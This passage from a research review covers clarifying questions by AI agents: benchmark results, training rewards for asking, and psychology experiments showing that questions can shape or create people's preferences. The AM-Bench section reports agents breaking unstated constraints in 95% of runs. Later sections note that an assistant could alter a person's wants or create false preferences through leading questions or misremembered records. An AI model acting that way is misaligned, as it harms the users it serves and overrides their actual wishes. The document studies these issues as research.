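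| Missing information | Known from the start | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tasks with software tools | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, short tasks with software tools | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, repairing code | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, repairing code | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

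In the short tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. Information about the input helped less at the start and lost its value more gradually.

Gulati and colleagues explain the difference by how much of the work depends on the missing fact:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work so far that depends on it)

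Nearly everything an agent does depends on its goal. In one task, the user wanted a file suitable for a spreadsheet but didn't specify the format, and the agents chose JSON instead of CSV. Those that learned of the mistake halfway through often had to discard several steps. By the 90% point, they had finished the job in the wrong format. When the instructions for another task left out which table held the customer records, the agents eventually found it by looking through the database. Observing in this way made the question less necessary as the work went on.

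The paper's summary goes further and states that any clarification after the halfway point leaves an agent worse off than no clarification at all. The code-repair results contradict this: agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. Perhaps a programmer's work is easier to revise than the short tasks were. Each row also covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so individual figures such as the dip to 67% mean little. In the third test, which imitates office work, agents failed so often even with full information that when they learned the goal made no clear difference.

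These figures measure only the benefit of an answer, because the messages arrived without anyone being interrupted by a question. Accounting for interruptions strengthens the case for asking about goals early, when the answer is most useful. Someone who has just given an agent a task is still thinking about it, so a question disrupts her less than it would an hour later, when she is doing something else.

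The agents Gulati and colleagues tested did not ask early. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran three models from 2025 through 100 sessions each on seven office tasks, let them question a simulated user, and warned them that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in only 3%, although GPT-5.2 asked more often and earlier, and its questions tended to be more specific. The models differ in too many other ways for this to show that fewer questions are better, but it does show that an agent can ask often and still fail in nearly all its sessions.

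## Whether more capable models ask better questions

Asking well takes three skills: noticing that a request is ambiguous, judging whether a question is worth asking, and choosing one that brings out the missing information. If a user says "book us somewhere nice for Friday", an assistant might not consider that "nice" could mean somewhere for a special occasion. It might consider this but book the usual place without asking. Or it might ask whether the user likes Italian food, which wouldn't reveal whether Friday is a special occasion.

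All three skills depend partly on reasoning, so more capable models ought to be better at them. Newer models ask much more often than older ones. But the models that do best with full instructions are not reliably the best at asking, and a model that reasons for longer may ask less.

### Newer models ask more often

The clearest sign of progress comes from *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), which gave 25 models 500 invented requests that each lacked a crucial piece of information. OpenAI's o3 model marked every response out of ten and took off four points if the questions missed the most important gap. The average score was 24.2%. Twelve of the older models scored under 10% and almost never asked anything. The newest models (GPT-5 with and without extended thinking, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1, all from the summer of 2025) scored between 62% and 81%.

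The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, doesn't fit this trend. It scored 66.9%, but its score dropped when the researchers added almost anything to the request, such as a word limit. Its questions may have been a habitual response to only one style of request. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not consistently lead a model to ask questions.

Every request in the test needed a clarifying question, so a model that always asked before acting could have scored well. The scores therefore measure how willing models are to ask and how well they choose their questions, but not whether they can recognize when a question is unnecessary.

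### Noticing a gap without asking about it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested separately whether models notice ambiguity and whether they ask for clarification. They used 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. The ten models were fairly old and included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, even the model that sought clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

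Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages raised their average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but they asked clarifying questions even less often. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treated the passages as a sign that the question had an answer, without checking whether it had several.

The gap between noticing and asking is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Several models called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so what looks like noticing was partly a general tendency to say "ambiguous". In the second task, the models were also told to answer, which discouraged questions.

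Newer models also tend to answer before asking. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with a simulated user who had one reading of each question in mind. The user corrected wrong assumptions, answered relevant questions, and otherwise told the model to use its best judgement. Both models usually answered straight away when given no hint that the questions were ambiguous. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 different instructions, and the table shows its results on factual questions.

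| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations with none of these faults | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% | 63.5% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% | 59.8% |
| Detailed advice on when and what to ask | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% | 64.7% |

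(Irrelevant questions count for less early in a conversation, when the model knows little about what the user means.)

The simple instruction to ask removed about two-thirds of the wrong assumptions, so GPT-5.4 could evidently find many of the gaps when prompted to look. But it also asked about things the user did not care about, and often asked the same thing twice. Repeating a question is a failure of reasoning, since the user's answer is already in the conversation. An AI coding tool had developed the detailed advice by reviewing 600 of GPT-5.4's conversations for recurring mistakes. That advice gave the best balance, although six in ten conversations still had at least one fault.

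Longer conversations make this judgement harder. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,120 dialogues in which some simulated users gave vague, contradictory or false replies. The models tended to answer too early, and their decisions got worse as the dialogues went on.

### Searching when a question would help

An assistant that can search the web can also deal with an unclear request by searching. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiscoBench, a set of 211 research tasks, mostly in Chinese, with 463 points at which the request is unclear or mistaken. For example, a request might describe a person in terms that fit several people, or ask for the "best" of something without giving a standard. At each step the agent can search, ask or answer. A simulated user has a clue for each of the 463 points and gives it if the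 agent asks a suitable question.

The researchers tested 11 models, first without mentioning ambiguity and then with a hint to look for it and ask questions when necessary. These are the results for five of them, as of June 2026.

| Model | Correct answers without hint | Correct answers with hint | Questions per task without hint | Questions per task with hint | Questions that led to progress, without hint |
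|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% | 0.84 | 1.40 | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 53.1% | 0.81 | 1.40 | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 38.9% | 0.58 | 1.05 | 88.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 16.1% | 15.2% | 0.61 | 1.10 | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% | 14.6% | 0.07 | 0.42 | 89.5% |

Models that asked more often did not necessarily ask better questions. Without the hint, MiniMax M2.7 asked almost nine times as often as Qwen3.6-Max, but a smaller share of its questions helped. However, Qwen3.6-Max's high success rate is based on only about 15 questions, which it may have asked where the missing information was most obvious.

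The hint made every model in the table ask more questions, but it raised accuracy by only about five percentage points on average across the ten models with results in both conditions. With it, Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions and got slightly fewer answers right. Even with the hint, the two models that asked the most averaged 1.4 questions per task, while the average task had 2.2 unclear points.

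The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*, a news article about the test, reports that when agents reached an unclear point, those that searched and then asked succeeded 93.4% of the time. Those that guessed directly succeeded 56.5% of the time, and those that searched repeatedly before guessing succeeded 51.9% of the time. The extra searching may not have caused the lower rate, because agents probably searched longest at the hardest points. A better comparison is with unambiguous versions of the tasks, where the models' accuracy was 27 to 40 percentage points higher. The models could evidently search well enough to solve many more tasks if they knew what the user meant.

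DiscoBench offers some support for both diagnoses. The agents lacked a fact that they could get only from the user. But the user was available and willing to supply it, so the agents showed poor judgement in not asking. If more capable models overcome this weakness, they will ask more questions on such tasks than today's models.

### Asking during long tasks

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could usually complete and removed one or two details from the instructions. They then compared how the agents did with and without a simulated user who could supply the missing details. The table covers two kinds of task and counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

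| Model | Software-tool tasks: attempts with a question | Solved alone → with the user | Code repair: attempts with a question | Solved alone → with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% → 78% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% → 72% | 12% | 69% → 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

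Every model did better on the software-tool tasks when it could ask the user. On the code tasks, three of the four models hardly asked. In about a third of those tasks, they didn't need to, because an agent could reliably work out the missing detail. But GPT-5.2 solved 22 more tasks out of 100 when it could ask, so the other models probably missed some useful questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in most of its attempts at one kind of task and few at the other, which suggests that a model's willingness to ask in one setting is a poor guide to its willingness in another.

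GPT-5.2, by contrast, asked too many questions. A language model that reviewed the agents' questions found unnecessary ones in 38% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included questions. On the software-tool tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 gained almost as much from the user as GPT-5.2 did, but it asked questions in fewer attempts and asked fewer in each.

Pu and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed some judgement about when to ask. They told it either that the user was sitting beside it waiting for questions or that the user was very busy. Across 300 attempts at the software-tool tasks, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy user 124. It asked most often when the missing detail was essential and least often when it could infer the detail. When the user was busy, each answer helped more on average, but the agent completed less of the work overall. An assistant that adjusts in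 this way is at least roughly weighing the value of a question against the burden on the user.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on 48 computer tasks. They ran each task with full instructions and in six versions where the goal, the context or the constraints on what the agent could do were vague or missing. They also ran each model in four *harnesses*, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

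How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. When instructions were incomplete, agents in one harness asked in 26.6% of runs, while those in the other three asked in 8.5% to 10.7%. The same model can therefore ask more often in one product than in another.

A model's success with full instructions was also a poor guide to its success with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded most often with full instructions, but came fourth and fifth out of five on average when the instructions were incomplete. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so an agent that stopped to ask usually failed the task. But the models' average ranking stayed the same when Huang and colleagues estimated how each agent would have done if a reply had given it the full instructions, so the lack of replies does not explain the drop.

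When the goal was missing, agents completed only 14% of tasks, and would have completed an estimated 38% if someone had answered their questions. The agents rarely asked about constraints. When these were missing, they completed 78% of tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but in 95% of runs they broke a rule they hadn't been told about.

A missing constraint is harder for an agent to notice than a missing goal, because the agent can still tell what to produce and the request looks complete. Suppose a woman tells her assistant to clear the old files out of a shared folder, forgetting that her accountant still needs some of them. Nothing in her message shows that anything is missing. To notice the problem, the assistant has to know what tends to go wrong when people delete shared files, and a more capable model could well be better at that.

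### Longer reasoning and larger models

Models differ in training as well as ability, so comparing them doesn't show what makes one ask more questions. Having the same model reason for longer is a cleaner test. In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, who developed the REVOIR method for weighing questions, ran this test on GPT-5.4-mini. They gave it ambiguous factual questions at five levels of reasoning effort and told it to reason, then either ask or answer. It asked very few questions at every level above "low". Its accuracy improved only slightly as effort increased, and not at every step.

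Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found similar trends in other reasoning models. They think the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer, not to consider whether they needed more information.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of the open model Qwen3, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to ask useful questions. On requests with missing information, the larger versions gave more correct final answers, but the 4-billion version was best at settling every point it needed to. A larger model can answer correctly while leaving part of a request unresolved, perhaps because it guesses better.

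Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found a clearer benefit from size. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5 on questions about financial tables. Some of the questions were ambiguous, for example because they didn't specify a year. The 3-billion-parameter version asked for clarification on 54% of the ambiguous questions and 18% of the clear ones, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so on 87% and 26%. The gap between the two rates grew from 36 percentage points to 61, so the larger model was much better at telling when a question was necessary. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the comparison shows only that the larger one learned more from training designed to make it ask.

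None of these tests covers the leading models released since September 2026, which are considerably more capable. It is therefore uncertain whether those models have better judgement about asking questions or mainly write better answers.

### Why models answer too soon

Training probably causes part of the problem. Su and Cardie point out that developers reward models for responses that people rate as helpful. If raters prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question, a model learns to answer even when it could recognise that a request is ambiguous. Su and Cardie did not test this explanation, but AssistanceZero's developers make a similar point about rewarding single responses.

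Imitating good examples may not be enough to teach a model to ask clarifying questions. Before using rewards, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 to copy conversations that included such questions. The model's answers improved, but it never asked a question when they tested it.

The tests that developers use may have a similar effect. Tao and colleagues note that well-known tests of search agents, such as GAIA and BrowseComp, assume that every request is complete. An agent gains nothing by asking questions on such a test, so a developer who trains for a high score has no reason to teach it to ask them.

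Some models also make poor use of the replies they get. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) studied six open models whose internal activity shows whether a question can be answered from the information given. They built a detector that reads this activity and makes the model ask when something is missing. Models with this detector had a success rate on the final task close to that of models with a perfect detector, but not reliably higher than that of models left alone. The remaining problem was mostly how the models used the clarification. A model that can't use the answers gets little reward for asking during training, so it has little chance to learn that asking is worthwhile.

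Developers' written rules call for better judgement than most of these tests found. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking, and to check with the user before doing anything costly or hard to reverse. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic wants Claude to ask about truly ambiguous requests but avoid holding up long tasks, for instance by making choices that people can see and reverse. Claude should still be ready to pause for confirmation just before a potentially destructive action.

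Under these rules, the model weighs the stakes against the interruption of asking, which is close to the value-of-information calculation. The rules don't specify how likely or how serious a mistake has to be before the model should ask, and no short rule could do so for every request. GPT-5.4's repeated and irrelevant questions show what can happen when a model follows an instruction to ask but can't make that calculation well.

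### Training models to ask

Li and colleagues try to teach this judgement directly, using one reward for asking at the right time and another for asking a good question. The first reward adds 0.3 points if the model asks about an ambiguous request and deducts 0.3 if it doesn't. It also deducts 0.3 if the model asks about a clear request. A model that simply answers a clear request gets no bonus or penalty.

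The second reward measures how much the user's reply helped. A separate copy of the model, which does not change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply:

reward for a question ∝ log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

If someone asks about a company's losses without naming a year, a reply that gives the year might raise the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, which scores log 4, or about 1.4. A reply that gives the company's address leaves the probability unchanged and scores zero. The model therefore learns to ask about the year.

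Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had no useful judgement about when to ask. When a prompt let it choose, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. Training made it ask more often about the ambiguous questions than the clear ones, and raised the score for its final answers from 0.48 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the first reward, the model asked about far fewer ambiguous questions, and without the second, it gave worse answers after asking. Noticing when to ask and finding a good question therefore seem to need separate training.

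This method needs someone to label each request as ambiguous or clear, and it treats every ambiguous request as worth a question. CLEAT instead measures what a question is worth to the model that asks it. From the same point in a conversation, the model tries asking a particular question several times and also tries carrying on without it:

value of the question = average result after asking it − average result after carrying on

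Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights with the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking the traveller which airline she prefers would reveal something about her but wouldn't help the agent choose. Asking when she has to arrive would improve the result, so only that question earns a reward.

CLEAT has to keep measuring these values because they change as the model learns. Asking helps more as the model gets better at using replies, and less as it gets better at working without them.

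On a simulated travel-planning test, this training raised the success rate of the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 from 27% to 64%, compared with 50% for the best other method. CLEAT normally uses a small second program to choose the questions, but the trained model still scored 59% without that program, so the model itself had learned to ask questions and use the replies. Guiding the training by information gain instead of measured value produced worse results on two customer-service tests than using no guidance.

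CLEAT compares asking with carrying on by replaying the same conversation many times with the same user, which is practical only if the user is simulated. A model trained this way might learn questions that suit the simulation but not people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) provides some evidence against that worry. It used simulated conversations to train models to ask about pictures that users wanted, such as one of a family having breakfast. The trained models also produced pictures closer to what people wanted when real users answered the questions, and the improvement came from better interaction rather than better guesses.

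## When answering a question creates the preference

Psychologists have gathered a good deal of evidence that people sometimes don't have a preference before they are asked. Both the missing-information and the weak-reasoning diagnosis assume that the preference already exists and that the assistant has to find out what it is. In most tests of clarifying questions, the simulated users likewise know the answers before the assistant asks.

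Suppose the assistant asks the woman how much extra she would pay for a table by the river, and she says $30. Her answer could mislead the assistant in three ways:

- **A misreported want.** She would happily pay $60, but the question came while she was thinking about the price of a starter, and she named too low a figure.
- **An altered want.** She was content with any table until the assistant mentioned the river. Now a table indoors would disappoint her.
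- **A constructed preference.** She had never thought about paying for a view. She formed a preference while answering, because the assistant asked for a figure.

The assistant receives the same reply in all three cases. If she misreported a want, a better question would have drawn a more accurate answer. If she constructed the preference, no earlier guess about it could have been right or wrong, so the idea of an information limit doesn't apply. Experiments rarely show which case occurred, and researchers often disagree about how to interpret the same result.

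### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked students about the same bets in two ways. The bets came in pairs with nearly equal average winnings. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was riskier, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one if they owned a ticket for it.

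Someone with a consistent preference between two bets should put the higher price on the one they chose. Yet 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one. Careless slips can't explain this, because they would produce reversals in both directions. Students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one in 42.5% of cases, and the opposite reversal occurred in only 3.1%. The students also felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the ones they stuck to.

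Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price bets and choose between them in different ways. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it down for the risk, but not far enough, so bets with big prizes get high prices. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, and the chance of winning counts for more.

Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with a student who three times chose a bet with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points over one with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600. He priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and then 550. Anyone who took his answers literally could sell him the riskier bet for 550, let him swap it for the safer bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would then own neither bet and be 150 points poorer, and they could repeat the trades.

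In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money. They saw every bet three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave a final one. Eleven still reversed at least some of their preferences. The experimenter then pointed out the inconsistency and pressed them to resolve it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing how someone could take their points. The other two refused, insisting that both answers reflected their true feelings.

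The six who gave way easily may have misreported what they wanted. For the two who refused, it is harder to say what the true ranking of the bets would be. An assistant that learned from their choices would give them a different bet from one that learned from their prices, though neither would have misread its evidence.

The effect has replicated well. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where a professional dealer ran the game and 44 people played with their own money. When players had chosen the safe bet, they put a higher price on the risky one in 185 of 229 cases, or 81%. The casino version also included bets with an expected loss. On these, players tended to overreact to the size of the possible loss, so the reversals went the other way. This rules out the explanation that people had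 named high prices just to keep the more exciting bets.

### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students about six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, an effectively random number. Then they named the most they would pay, knowing that they might really have to buy at a price based on their answers. The first price acted as an *anchor*, the psychologists' term for a number that pulls later answers toward it. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest numbers offered $16.

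Still, more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices instead of a single figure. Suppose someone would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. She might say either yes or no to paying $25 for the ordinary bottle. If she happens to say yes, she sets a precedent, and to be consistent she must then value the rare bottle at more than $25.

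This is a problem for an assistant that checks answers by asking related questions. If a person's first answer was arbitrary and she remembers it, her later answers will agree with it. The assistant will find a consistent set of prices and treat them as strong evidence of what she wants. Similarly, people who give the same survey answer two weeks apart may partly be remembering what they said the first time.

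Ariely and colleagues conclude that the students "did not have, or were unable to retrieve" values for the products, so the students may have either constructed a preference or misreported one they already had. The researchers tried to avoid this ambiguity by using an experience that people could sample first. They played 132 people an unpleasant noise through headphones, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Those asked about 50 cents later demanded about 60 cents on average, while those asked about 10 cents demanded 40. The difference persisted across all nine times they named a price.

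In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) went further and asked whether people know if an experience is good or bad. Ariely told his students that he would give a poetry reading. He asked some whether they would pay $2 to attend and others whether they would attend if he paid them $2. Once they learned that the reading was free, 35% of the first group were interested in coming, compared with only 8% of the second. In a later version, the students first heard a minute of the reading and could see that the last digit of their social security number decided which question they got. The gap was even wider, at 49% to 9%.

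### Whether the anchoring results hold up

These findings need independent support, because two of Ariely's other papers, neither of them about anchoring, have been retracted. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, concluded that someone had tampered with or fabricated the data behind his 2002 paper on procrastination. The journal retracted it within days, and Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) counts this as his second retraction.

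Other teams have tested the anchoring results, with mixed success. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the experiment with the unpleasant noise. The higher anchor raised prices by about 29%, roughly half the original effect and a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The team counted this as a failure to replicate. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who later exposed the procrastination data, disagreed. In a blog post, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), they pointed out that the new estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect even larger than the original.

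Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, ran a much larger test. Each of 316 people rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price of up to €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then named their lowest selling price. The fifth who rolled the highest prices asked for only 7% more than the fifth who rolled the lowest, a difference that chance could explain. In the 2003 experiment, the top fifth had offered two to three times as much as the bottom fifth.

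Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, came to the opposite conclusion. Across three experiments with 392 students, anchors strongly affected how much people would pay for things like chocolates and restaurant dinners. The source of the anchor, whether a social security number or a random-number generator, made no clear difference. When the researchers pooled their results with earlier ones, they still found an effect and no sign of publication bias.

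*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which combines 2,601 results on judgements of every kind, may explain some of the disagreement. The average effect of a high anchor is large, about 0.8 standard deviations. It shrinks, and may vanish, when the anchor is obviously random or when people have money at stake.

An assistant is unlikely to put obviously random numbers in its questions. If it asks a traveller whether $250 a night is all right, she has good reason to think hotels cost about that much, and should take it into account. Yoon and colleagues cite evidence that anchors have more influence when they seem relevant. So the failed replication with dice is only mildly reassuring about assistants, and the experiment in which students priced keyboards by their social security numbers probably exaggerates the danger.

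### Asking for reasons

An assistant that doubts an answer may ask the person to explain it. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested how explaining a preference affects people's judgement. They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams whose rankings by *Consumer Reports* experts ranged from 1st to 44th. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with a correlation of 0.55. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with the experts, with a correlation of 0.11.

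Wilson and Schooler think people often don't know why they like something. When asked why, they come up with reasons that are easy to put into words, such as a jam's lumpiness, and then adjust their opinion to fit.

People who disagree with experts about jam may not be mistaken, since they may really prefer the one experts ranked 44th. A 1993 experiment by Wilson and colleagues used a better measure, which was how happy people were with their choice later. Students picked a poster to take home, some after analysing their reasons for liking or disliking the posters. The students who analysed their reasons chose a different kind of poster from the others, and three weeks later they were less happy with their choice. Analysing their reasons seems to have temporarily changed what they wanted, so they chose a poster they liked less once the change wore off.

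The result does not mean that people choose better without thinking. A related claim, that people make better complex decisions after a period of distraction than after careful thought, failed in a large replication by Nieuwenstein and colleagues in 2015. The jam and poster experiments are small and concern matters of taste. Someone choosing a pension can probably give her real reasons.

### Defending a choice one did not make

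People will also give reasons for choices they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other one. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. The rest of the time, they explained why they had picked a face they had turned down, sometimes pointing to a feature that only the wrong face had. The researchers named this *choice blindness*.

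Hall and Johansson later moved the experiment to a supermarket, where shoppers tasted pairs of jams and smelled pairs of teas. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and only about half when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

The trick can also change what people want. In a 2014 study by the same group, people who were led to believe they had chosen a face became more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again. So an assistant can create a preference by getting its records wrong. If it tells the woman, "You said you liked the Thai place last time," when she had said the opposite, she may agree, explain what she liked about it, and be more willing to go back. Her agreement would look like strong evidence that the record was right.

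Choosing between strangers' faces has very little consequence. Almost everyone would notice if someone replaced their spouse or their job, and the findings on choice blindness don't suggest otherwise.

### Questions that change behaviour

In 1993, Vicki Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein studied how asking people whether they intend to buy something affects what they buy, using market-research data from more than 40,000 households. Among households that were asked whether they intended to buy a car in the next six months, about 3.3% bought one, compared with 2.4% of households that weren't asked. People who had little intention of buying became less likely to buy when they were asked repeatedly. Both effects were weaker among people who already had experience with the product.

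Later studies found smaller effects. Wood and colleagues (2016) combined 116 tests of whether asking people about their intentions, or asking them to predict their behaviour, changes what they do. They found that asking raised the behaviour by about 0.24 standard deviations. Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), who looked only at randomised trials on health behaviour such as exercise and screening, found an effect of 0.09 standard deviations and signs that biased methods and selective publication had inflated it.

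Questions like these may bring to mind a want that people already had, rather than alter what they want. That would explain why repeated questions pushed unwilling people further away from buying. But the effect matters to an assistant under either explanation, because the proof that a free, truthful answer never lowers expected utility assumes that asking the question doesn't change the utilities.

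Suppose an evening at her usual restaurant would be worth 10 to the woman. The assistant asks whether she isn't tired of the place. The question makes her a little tired of it, and now the usual restaurant is worth 7 to her and the best alternative is worth 8. She answers truthfully, the assistant books the alternative, and she gets an evening worth 8 instead of 10. An assistant that values questions only for the information they provide will never count this loss.

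### The case for stable preferences

Many economists find this less troubling than psychologists do. Charles Plott proposed the "discovered preference hypothesis", that people have stable preferences but need practice and real incentives to discover them. If he is right, people behave oddly in a laboratory mostly because the task is new to them.

The experimenters' choices of material give this view some support. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their pairs of bets to produce reversals, and the two bets in a pair were worth almost the same. The student who could have lost 150 points a round was choosing between bets with average winnings of 386 and 385 points, so outside the laboratory his choice would hardly have mattered. Lichtenstein and Slovic observe that people who use rough methods assume that the world, unlike the experiment, is not designed to exploit them. Ariely and colleagues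 say they deliberately picked an ambiguous experience for the poetry experiments, and that some experiences are clearly good or bad. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that their anchors may have failed because most people know roughly what a bottle of wine is worth to them.

Most of what an assistant handles every day is familiar too. The woman knows whether she eats meat and whether she can stand loud music, and no anchor will change that. Even the students whose prices were arbitrary knew which of the two wines was better and valued the keyboard above the trackball. An assistant can therefore trust people's rankings of similar things more than the dollar values they give.

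The evidence that practice reveals a person's true preferences is weaker. Nine rounds of the unpleasant noise did not remove the effect of the anchor. After Ioannidis and colleagues let people trade their wine in small markets, the prices named by members of the same market moved closer together, especially in the larger of these markets. But the traders may have adopted each other's valuations rather than discovered their own.

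Ariely and colleagues also argue that people are least likely to be familiar with the decisions that matter most. People buy wine often, but they rarely marry, emigrate or choose a career, and each of these choices brings a mix of good and bad experiences that are hard to add up. None of the experiments tested decisions this big. People may construct their preferences about such decisions, but they also think about them for months, and no participant spent that long thinking about the poetry.

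### Finding out by trying

Someone who has never eaten Thai food has no settled preference about it, but there may already be a fact about how much she would enjoy it. She can discover this fact by eating there. Chan and colleagues modelled an assistant that helps a person in this position. In a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in statistics, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and has to learn which is best while playing. In the *assistive* version, each round has three steps:

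1. The human suggests an option, based on how past options turned out.
2. The robot picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The human experiences the result. The robot never sees how good it was, and can only watch what she suggests next.

If she already knew what she liked and only slipped occasionally, the robot could pick whatever she suggested most often and make only a limited number of mistakes, however long they played. Chan and colleagues prove that if she is still learning what she likes, a robot following the same policy can keep making mistakes forever.

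Suppose a diner knows that her usual Italian restaurant is worth 6 to her. The Thai place would be worth 8 on average, but on her one visit the food was unusually bad and the meal was worth only 4. She now suggests the Italian place every week. An assistant that treats this as a settled preference keeps booking it, and she never learns that she would usually like the Thai place more. A better assistant would book the Thai place a few more times before relying much on her suggestions.

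The researchers trained neural networks to assist simulated people over 50 rounds of choosing among four options that each paid either 1 or nothing. The table shows how much the assistance raised or lowered the reward, compared with leaving the person alone.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot that knows how she learns | Robot that assumes she already knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks what has been best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
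| Repeats an option after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options she has tried less | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot assumed that the person already knew what she wanted, its help was worse than no help in four of the five cases. With the right model, it helped everyone except the near-perfect learner, whose choices left little room for improvement. In a variant where the robot could either act or let the person act, it first tried options for her, then watched what she picked, and finally kept choosing what seemed best.

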